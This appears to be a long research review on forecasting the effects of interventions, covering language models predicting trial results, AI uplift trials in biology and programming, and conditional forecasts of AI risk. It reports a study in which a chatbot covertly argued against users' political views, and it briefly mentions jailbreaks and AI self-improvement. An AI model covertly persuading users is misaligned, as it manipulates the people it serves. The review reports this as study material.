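IARPA's FOCUS programme tested what it calls counterfactual forecasts, which are statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which 30 superforecasters answered about 100 questions across four simulations and competed with three other teams.

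One question was about a game of Civilization V in which the Inca had become the strongest power. Forecasters read a 57-page history and then estimated how the Inca would have fared if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. Ezra Karger, a superforecaster who later worked on ForecastBench-Sim, started with a base rate from 50 practice games with six players each, or 300 cases, and only then considered the river.

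Quartz reports that the superforecasters succeeded at these tasks, which suggests that some of their skill carries over to forecasting effects. But they already knew what had happened in the original game, whereas someone forecasting the effect of a law doesn't know what will happen with the law or without it. In Bernard and Schoenegger's study of real trials, experienced forecasters beat academics only on the ranges they gave.

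In a later FOCUS experiment, reported in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three answered what-if questions about simulated games. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the factual outcomes made the teams' answers slightly worse, by 0.0019. The difference is too small to show that the two skills are unrelated, but the result doesn't support choosing people to forecast effects based on their accuracy about facts.

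### Why the two records are hard to compare

People who forecast events usually find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links calibration to the kind of feedback people receive. Someone who forecasts a policy's effect seldom gets such feedback. If she predicts that a law will reduce accidents "all else equal" and accidents rise, she can always say that something else changed.

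But feedback does not guarantee improvement. In the social trends study, teams that saw six months of results and revised their forecasts became more accurate, but new teams with the same data were just as accurate. The extra data seem to have helped more than the chance to learn from earlier mistakes.

Base rates are also easier to find for many events than for effects. A forecaster can count how often borders have moved or governments have fallen. To forecast an effect, she needs earlier trials of similar interventions, and researchers may have tested only the interventions they found promising.

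The choice of questions affects how hard it looks to forecast events or effects. *Long range subjective probability* used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear status, which rarely change, to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. The social trends study began during the first months of the pandemic, when past data were an unusually poor guide. Trials tend to leave out easy questions, because researchers seldom pay to test something whose effect everyone already knows.

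The geopolitical tournaments and surveys about trials also differ in incentives and effort. The tournaments rewarded teams for finding the most accurate methods, and forecasters could update their answers as news arrived. A typical survey about a trial takes only minutes, and forecasters answer it once. Some of the gap between the tournament results and the nudge forecasts may come from effort and teamwork rather than from the difference between events and effects.

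No large study has scored the same people on a broad set of matched events and effects. The German experiment had thousands of forecasters but only two effects. Researchers could fill this gap with ordinary surveys about trials. They would ask people to predict the comparison group's outcome, reveal it, and then ask them to predict the effect. Over many trials, this would show whether the people who best predict the comparison group's outcomes also best predict the effects.

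## How well language models predict trial results

Recent language models forecast the effects of economic programmes much more accurately than simple benchmarks do, even when the results came out after the models' training ended. It is less clear whether they forecast better than people, because the largest test of recent models had no human forecasts of the same effects. A test on medical trials also found that a model can score well mostly from information about the disease and the patients, and that information about the treatment adds only a little. This is a problem for forecasting the effects of a policy with no precedent, because the policy itself is the unfamiliar part.

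### Forecasts for 36 economics papers

Vivalt looked for economics papers whose results first became public in 2026 and whose researchers had described the study in detail in a public registry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used these descriptions to write questions about the effects, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. Neither model received the papers. Six models then forecast the effects without internet access or any other tools.

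Vivalt kept a question only if the paper reported a result that matched it closely enough. This left 1,459 effects from 36 papers, on subjects such as AI tutoring, help for job seekers and rewards for using less electricity at peak times. GPT-6 Astra had the latest knowledge cutoff, so Vivalt scored it only on the 862 effects in 21 papers released since May. The table compares all six models on those 21 papers.

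| Forecast | Average squared error | Share of error removed, compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0% |

The largest gap between models is between GPT-5.1 and the rest, and some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. On the 538 questions where Vivalt's correction for noise in the trials was possible, Astra's corrected error was 62% lower than the error from always predicting zero.

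Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, which is less than 3 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people have. Its mean absolute error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098 SD, because some misses were much bigger. A few papers account for much of Astra's squared error, but leaving out any single paper still leaves it between 0.018 and 0.022.

Zero and the average of the other papers are easy benchmarks because neither uses any information about the study. Vivalt's method is a harder benchmark because it predicts a study's result from other studies of the same programme and outcome. The effects in that older data were larger. After Vivalt scaled them down to the size of the recent effects, the method had an average squared error of 0.035, compared with Astra's 0.021. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), so the model may not predict results better than a careful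 summary of earlier trials.

### The size of the forecasts and the width of the ranges

The newest models' forecasts needed little shrinking, with a slope b of 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5. When Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the actual difference averaged 0.086 SD.

These slopes depend heavily on two papers, though. Every question is weighted equally in the slopes, and 594 of the 862 questions come from a study of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and a study of whether nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races. Both plans that the models read included findings from a pilot. The nursing-home plan reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in the pilot, a strong hint about the full study's results. The errors in the table are less affected because they weight every paper equally. When Vivalt left out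 all the papers with pilot findings, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero.

For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results. GPT-5.1's ranges contained 65%, the only shortfall too large to be explained by chance. By contrast, all three groups of people in Bernard and Schoenegger's study of long-run effects were overconfident.

The ranges could also help a funder decide what to test. A treatment with a modest central forecast but a high upper limit might turn out very well. Choosing the top tenth of treatments by upper limit instead of central forecast would change 21% to 40% of the funder's choices. But the upper limit also allows for noise in the trial, so it may be high only because the trial is small.

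### Whether the models had seen the results

A model may reproduce a trial's results from its training data instead of predicting them, which researchers call leakage. Vivalt used only papers released after each model's cutoff and also searched for earlier traces of the findings in conference abstracts, slides, authors' websites and news reports. The search ruled out several papers, including one whose author had described a similar finding in the media without mentioning the experiment. Vivalt also had the models list any results they recalled. They listed none for the papers in the study but some for papers Vivalt had excluded, so this check can catch at least some leaks.

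If some results had leaked to the models, a few papers should be unusually easy to forecast. Vivalt therefore removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the total, and every model still predicted better than the average of the other papers.

Hints could still have reached the models through the plans, because researchers sometimes revise a plan after data start to come in. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, dates from May 2026 and included figures on how much students had used the tutor. Vivalt removed those figures before giving the plan to the models, and the researchers say they fixed their main analyses beforehand. But an outsider can't tell whether early data influenced other revisions.

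The studies may also have been unusually easy to forecast. Vivalt chose studies with detailed descriptions, and the models tended to do better when the description was longer. Only about a tenth of the original questions remained after matching and checking. A city with a two-page proposal would probably get less accurate forecasts than those Astra made from full research plans.

Vivalt collected no human forecasts of these effects. The human forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform are not a substitute, because they concern other trials, which may have been harder or easier to predict.

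### Comparisons with people on the same experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and colleagues compared a language model's forecasts with people's in a study published in *Nature* in 2026. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answer each survey as a range of imaginary Americans would, rather than asking it to predict the effects directly. The forecast for each effect was the difference between the simulated answers under two conditions.

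The forecasts correlated strongly with the results and were about as accurate as people's combined forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have seen, so exposure to the results in training does not explain the accuracy.

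GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how big effects would be. In a commentary on the *Nature* study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that the forecast effects were around twice as big as the real ones. Combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results there, but about as strongly as experts' combined forecasts did.

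A forecast that is double the true effect needs to be cut by 50%, while forecasts from the newest models in Vivalt's test needed a correction of only 10% to 14%. Newer models may judge the size of effects better, or asking for an effect directly may work better than simulating respondents. The two studies also covered different kinds of experiments, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

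Language models have quickly become better at predicting trial results. *Can large language models help predict results* reports that GPT-4's forecasts for the experiment on how people judge angry men and women had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Forecasts by 119 researchers had a correlation of 0.87.

### Parity with superforecasters on events

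Models have probably also caught up with the best human forecasters of events. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions on topics such as economic data, conflicts and elections. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would draw level in November 2026.

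Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so a model may do well by copying a market.

A newer comparison also found people and bots nearly level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

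Models that forecast events well may not predict the effects of interventions well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think that models still trail the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The models in the Freeciv simulations also sized their revisions poorly, which suggests the same weakness.

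### Hiding the treatment from the model

A model can forecast a treatment's effect well without understanding the treatment. For example, if drugs for a bowel disease usually raise the recovery rate by 10 to 20 percentage points over placebo, the model can forecast 15 points for any new one and usually be within 5 points of the result.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how much of a model's accuracy comes from such knowledge. Koyun took 7,207 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and had each model forecast the difference between the treated group and the comparison group twice. One description named the treatment. The other left out everything that identified it, but kept the disease, the patients, the outcome and the type of comparison. Koyun then calculated

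interventional skill = 1 − (error with the treatment named / error with the treatment hidden).

The score is zero if knowing the treatment does not change the error. The table covers 878 comparisons from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. The benchmark is the average effect in earlier trials, and all errors are squared.

| Model | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment named | Interventional skill (95% range) |
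|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Sonnet 5 removed 57% of the benchmark's error with the treatment's name and description and 46% without them, so about four-fifths of its advantage over the benchmark did not depend on that information. The statistical model did worse with the treatment information, which seems only to have added noise.

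The test understates Sonnet 5's knowledge of treatments, because the text left after removing the treatment still contains clues to it. From that text, Haiku 4.5 identified the correct class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with 2% and 1% by chance. Sonnet 5's forecasts also changed sensibly when Koyun changed the treatment. Swapping the two groups reversed the sign of the forecast in 86% of cases where Sonnet 5 had predicted a noticeable effect. Replacing the drug with an irrelevant one, such as an allergy pill in trials for heart and metabolic disease, made the predicted effects smaller.

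Leakage is harder to rule out here than in Vivalt's study. None of the 878 comparisons came after Sonnet 5's cutoff, so seeing a drug's name may have led it to reproduce a result from its training data. Koyun could check for this only with Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after Llama's cutoff. Llama's interventional skill on these was 0.01, with a 95% range of −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether leakage had improved its predictions on the older trials.

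Vivalt did not test the models with the treatments hidden, so some of their advantage over the benchmarks may also come from information about the outcome measured and the people studied. For example, a model might predict a larger change in test scores than in attendance for any school programme, because school programmes usually change test scores more.

### Forecasting a policy with no precedent

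Suppose a city is considering a tax on empty shops that no other city has tried, and asks a model how many fewer shops would be empty. The model has read about shops, landlords and other taxes, but not about the results of this one. Vivalt's test gives little evidence of how accurate the model's answer will be, because 37 of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with used random assignment, mostly to test things such as messages, payments and training. The other two covered bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid.

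The city can run Koyun's test on its own question. It would get one forecast from the full proposal and another with the tax described only as "a new city policy". If the model forecasts a fall of 10% with the full proposal and 9% without the details, nearly all of the forecast reflects what the model would predict for city policies in general. The forecast may still be the best available guess, but it gives the city little reason to prefer the tax to another policy. The city could also replace the tax with a measure that should have no effect on shops. If the forecast barely changes, the model is not using the details of the policy.

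Two forecasts that differ widely would show that the details affect the model's forecasts, but not that it accounts for them correctly. Sonnet 5 could draw on the published record of similar drugs, which Koyun suggests is the likely source of its skill. A model forecasting the effects of a policy with no precedent would have no such record.

The city should also widen the model's ranges, because the good coverage in Vivalt's test did not appear in other fields. In the medical trials, Sonnet 5's 90% ranges contained only 70% of the results. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 to forecast how changes to machine-learning experiments would affect their results, and in one set of tasks its 80% ranges contained only 51%. If the errors follow a bell curve, Sonnet 5's ranges would have needed to be about 60% wider and DeepSeek's more than 80% wider. The city can't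 calculate the right adjustment for its tax, but these two cases suggest how large it might be.

A convincing explanation is not a reason to trust a forecast more. Ning and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek made more accurate forecasts after reading an explanation of why a change should work, and could not confirm that it did. In experiments on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, explanations reduced the spread of repeated forecasts by about 65% but barely changed the average error.

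The city also can't learn much about the model's accuracy by running it several times. In Vivalt's test, Astra's answers to the same question differed by only 0.011 SD on average between two runs, but missed the result by 0.098 SD. Most of the error was common to both runs, so averaging the answers would remove very little of it. The city would probably gain more by adding forecasts that people write down before they see the model's answer.

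For a policy about AI, the model also has to predict how capable AI will be when the policy takes effect. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A model could understand the policy well and still get its effect wrong because it misjudged AI progress.

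## What experts expected from trials of AI, and what the trials found

Experts have forecast the results of at least two randomized trials of AI assistance. In both, they expected AI to help people much more than it did. One tested beginners in a biology laboratory, and the other tested experienced programmers. Both used models from 2025, and the programming result is probably out of date.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

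Language models can answer hard questions about biology, but this doesn't show whether they can help an untrained person do laboratory work. Researchers call the improvement that access to AI causes "uplift". Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, measured it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants worked for eight weeks, without human help, on tasks with both medical uses and potential for misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off.

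Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, and so did four in the group with language models (5.2%).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people in a survey to predict both percentages, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet alone | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
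|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Virologists and 30 biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |

The superforecasters came closest on both percentages, and the virologists were furthest off, overestimating one group by 23 points and the other by 35. Much of the virologists' error cancels when one percentage is subtracted from the other, so they overestimated the effect of the models by about 11 points, compared with about 9 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were much better than the virologists at predicting how beginners would do, but only slightly better at predicting how much AI would help them. A benchmark forecast of no effect would have been off by 1.4 points.

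The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the effect people expected. Suppose one person forecasts 5% and 10% for the two groups, another 10% and 40%, and a third 30% and 35%. The medians are 10% and 35%, which are 25 points apart, but two of the three people expected a difference of 5 points.

The groups of forecasters were also small, and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts at random, the superforecasters still had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

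### What the laboratory trial could detect

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of the effect is imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the difference of about −10 to +7 points. The 15 points implied by the overall medians is well outside that range, while the superforecasters' 8 points is just outside it.

The forecasts look more accurate as ratios. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, using a method they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that the models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 is almost the same, and the other groups' ratios are within the range. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without the models, a ratio of 1.3 adds only about 2 percentage points. The virologists expected an increase of 10 points mainly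 because they thought far more beginners would succeed without the models.

Other results suggested a small benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the language-model group than in the comparison group reached the step, even though fewer finished.

The research team had also been too optimistic. It planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with the models, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the success rate the team observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 320 people per group.

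### How the results changed forecasts of an outbreak

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the paper says that most lowered theirs slightly. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

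A small change may be reasonable. "Human-caused" outbreaks include accidents at professional laboratories, and a trial with beginners says little about those.

Forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% succeeded without them. Given that result, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, up from 0.3%. Such a result would also suggest that models had become more capable in other ways, so the increase does not measure the harm from helping beginners.

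### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran its trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

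In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, though they had expected to take 24% less time. Outside experts were further off, with economists expecting 39% less time and machine learning experts 38% less. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that these forecasts came from 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts.

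The outside experts had a financial incentive to forecast accurately. Each could earn $50 minus a penalty based on the squared error in the ratio of time without AI to time with it. A forecast that AI would reduce time by 39% would have earned about $18, and a forecast of no effect about $49.

The programmers barely changed their minds after using the tools. At the end of the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They had done each task only once, so they could not directly compare times with and without AI. The beginners in the laboratory did change their minds between the second week and the eighth. Those with language models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

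People can also underestimate AI's effect. Lobentanzer describes an earlier trial in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, finished a simple standard task 56% faster but estimated their own gain at about 35%. The task was self-contained, whereas METR's programmers worked in large projects that they already knew well. The kind of work may therefore affect whether forecasts of AI's effect are too high.

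### Why METR's follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they do not trust the results, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. The table gives the estimates that METR (2026) published with that warning.

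| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If she excludes three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the study, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the study would find a saving of only 7%.

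METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some programmers now had several AI agents working at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up now and that its estimates are likely too low, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

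The people who expect the most from AI are the least willing to work without it, so trials that require this lose the people whose forecasts most need checking.

The programmers' forecasts may still have helped identify the tasks that AI would speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports an estimated speedup of 6% across all tasks in the second experiment, and 12% on the tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

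*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* argues that nobody is likely to repeat the original measurement, because AI tools are now so widely used. Surveys are easier to run, but their results are less trustworthy. In a May 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR advises scepticism about that figure.

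METR has since compared two models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus users achieved in eight. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

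### Trials of persuasion and tutoring

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The researchers expected nearly everyone in this group to encounter the subject at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and the share reached 60% by the end of the eight weeks.

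The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 0.36 SD. Low exposure explains only part of this gap. If the hidden arguments affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 SD, which is about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Most earlier evidence on AI persuasion came from experiments that paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot. Anyone who used those results to predict how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use would have overestimated the effect roughly tenfold.

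Other trials from 2026 found large effects.

- **Tutoring.** *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that an AI tutor raised pupils' science scores by 0.33 SD, although 31% of the pupils did not take the final test. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.
- **Persuasion.** In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

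Someone who expected AI to have about the same effect as the average development programme (0.12 SD) would have underestimated the science tutor's effect by almost two-thirds. Routinely lowering every forecast about AI could therefore cause errors too.

Of the 2026 trials, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* comes closest to testing a safety measure. The researchers randomly chose some people to read a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, and the warning gave some protection. No outside forecasts of the tutoring, fundraising or warning results appear to have been published, so we can't tell whether experts would have overestimated or underestimated the effects.

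### What two trials can show

The laboratory trial had 77 forecasters and the programming trial had 88 outside experts, but the two trials give only two results to check forecasts against. If experts were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate an effect, they would still overestimate it in both trials one time in four. Surprising results also attract more attention, so the best-known AI trials may be the ones that experts predicted worst. A stronger reason to suspect that experts are too optimistic about AI is that forecasters overestimate the effects of most other interventions too.

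Two results are also too few to show how to correct experts' forecasts. Halving the forecasts would have reduced the errors in both trials, but shrinking a forecast doesn't change its direction. The economists would still have expected AI to reduce the time programmers needed by about 20%, when it actually increased that time by 19%.

Experts have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. Respondents to a 2025 biosecurity survey expected AI capabilities to arrive years later than they did. A model can score better on tests than experts expected and still give people little help, because they also have to use it well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture of their work to the models.

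### How quickly the results age

In less than a year, METR's estimate of AI's effect on its original programmers went from 19% more time on tasks to 18% less. Only ten of the 16 programmers returned, and they held back some tasks, so the change isn't a reliable measure of progress, but it shows that an old result may be far from the current effect.

If SE is a trial's standard error and D is the typical change in the true effect since the trial, the typical error in using the old result today is

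√(SE² + D²).

The standard error of METR's first trial was about 9 points. If the effect typically changes by 20 points before someone uses the result, the estimate will typically be off by about 22 points by then. Collecting four times as much data would halve the standard error but reduce this typical error only to about 20.5 points. When models are changing this fast, a second trial is more useful than a larger first one.

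How quickly a trial's result goes out of date also depends on why AI helped or failed to help. If beginners in the laboratory failed because they lacked practical skill, better models might make little difference. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was part of the problem. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with language models had a workable plan before they began the practical work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans counted 29, of whom 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

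The people in the outbreak survey expected little change. After learning the 2025 results, they forecast that 7% of the language-model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of their forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. Their agreement is weak evidence of how certain the result is, especially since they had seen one another's earlier forecasts.

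The persuasion result may remain valid for longer, because most people rarely talk to a chatbot about basic income and a better model would not necessarily change that.

New AI models come out faster than trials can test them. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for METR (2026), notes that AI companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The same writer proposes running such trials about every six months, or recruiting participants continuously if decision-makers need constant evidence. *StudentBench* did something similar by adding new AI tutors as they became available. Forecast questions for such trials should name specific models, because a forecast about "AI" that is right for the models available in spring could be wrong by autumn.

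## Forecasts of AI risk if a safeguard is adopted

Most published forecasts about AI policy are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of a disaster if governments or companies adopt a safeguard and the chance if they do not. As in the job training example, the difference between those two numbers may not equal the safeguard's effect. It can even have the wrong sign, making a rule that prevents harm appear to cause it.

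### The risk of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

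| Assumption | Experts' median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes safeguards under which AI companies would not offer the most advanced models for public download and would protect them against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

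If the safeguards caused the whole difference between the last two rows, they would cut the risk by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Both rows assume that AI has given non-experts the same ability, which removes one obvious reason for the risks to differ, but others remain. Governments that all require DNA screening may also be better at spotting outbreaks, which could explain part of the fall. Or they may have acted after a narrow escape in a more dangerous world, in which case the safeguards would reduce the risk by more than the difference between the rows. The 0.4% is also for the whole package, so a legislator who can pass only the screening law cannot use it to estimate that law's effect.

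The 1.5% is further from an estimate of a causal effect, because a high test score does not itself cause epidemics. An AI system that matched the virologists would probably have other new abilities too, and the experts' answer includes the risk from all of them.

Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. AI had probably also passed a second threshold, for long answers to questions about biological threats.

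Judging by the experts' own forecasts, AI passing the test should have alarmed them. An overall forecast is an average of the forecasts for each case, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If AI then passes, her forecast should rise to 1.5%. Yet after o3 had passed, the panel that forecast the laboratory trial for Parry and colleagues gave a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two panels were different, and medians hide individual views, so this doesn't show that the experts failed to follow their own forecasts. But it would be unwise to assume that people will revise their estimates as their conditional forecasts imply.

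### A workshop on AI policy

In 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists for two days. An average of five or six people answered each question, and Will Aldred's report for Metaculus gives their median forecasts. Several questions were about AI systems that improve themselves by rewriting the software around a language model.

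| Policy by 2027 | Chance of the policy | Chance of self-improvement with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions to stop models from calling themselves | 7% | 67% | 90% |
| The same, plus a US ban on openly releasing powerful models | 5% | 60% | 90% |

Aldred concludes that people worried about self-improving systems could achieve a lot by making these policies more likely. In drawing this conclusion, Aldred treats the gaps of 23 and 30 points as effects of the policies.

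Another forecast from the workshop shows why this is risky. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a head of state or senior minister of a major power to express concern in public. On those numbers, learning that the United States had adopted the limits would triple the odds that a catastrophe had happened. Forecasts of risk if the limits are adopted therefore partly reflect the risk after a catastrophe.

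Some conditional forecasts are instead used to find which questions matter most to a forecast of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 questions about events that would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 if each event happened and if it did not. The researchers scored questions by the expected change in a forecast from learning the answer. A question about large-scale deaths caused by AI scored 6.34% of the maximum, and one about limits on computing power scored 0.13%.

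The scores are a guide to which news to watch for. Each score depends on how likely an event is and how far it would move the forecast, so an excellent policy that nobody expects to pass scores close to zero. The low score for limits therefore does not mean that they would achieve little.

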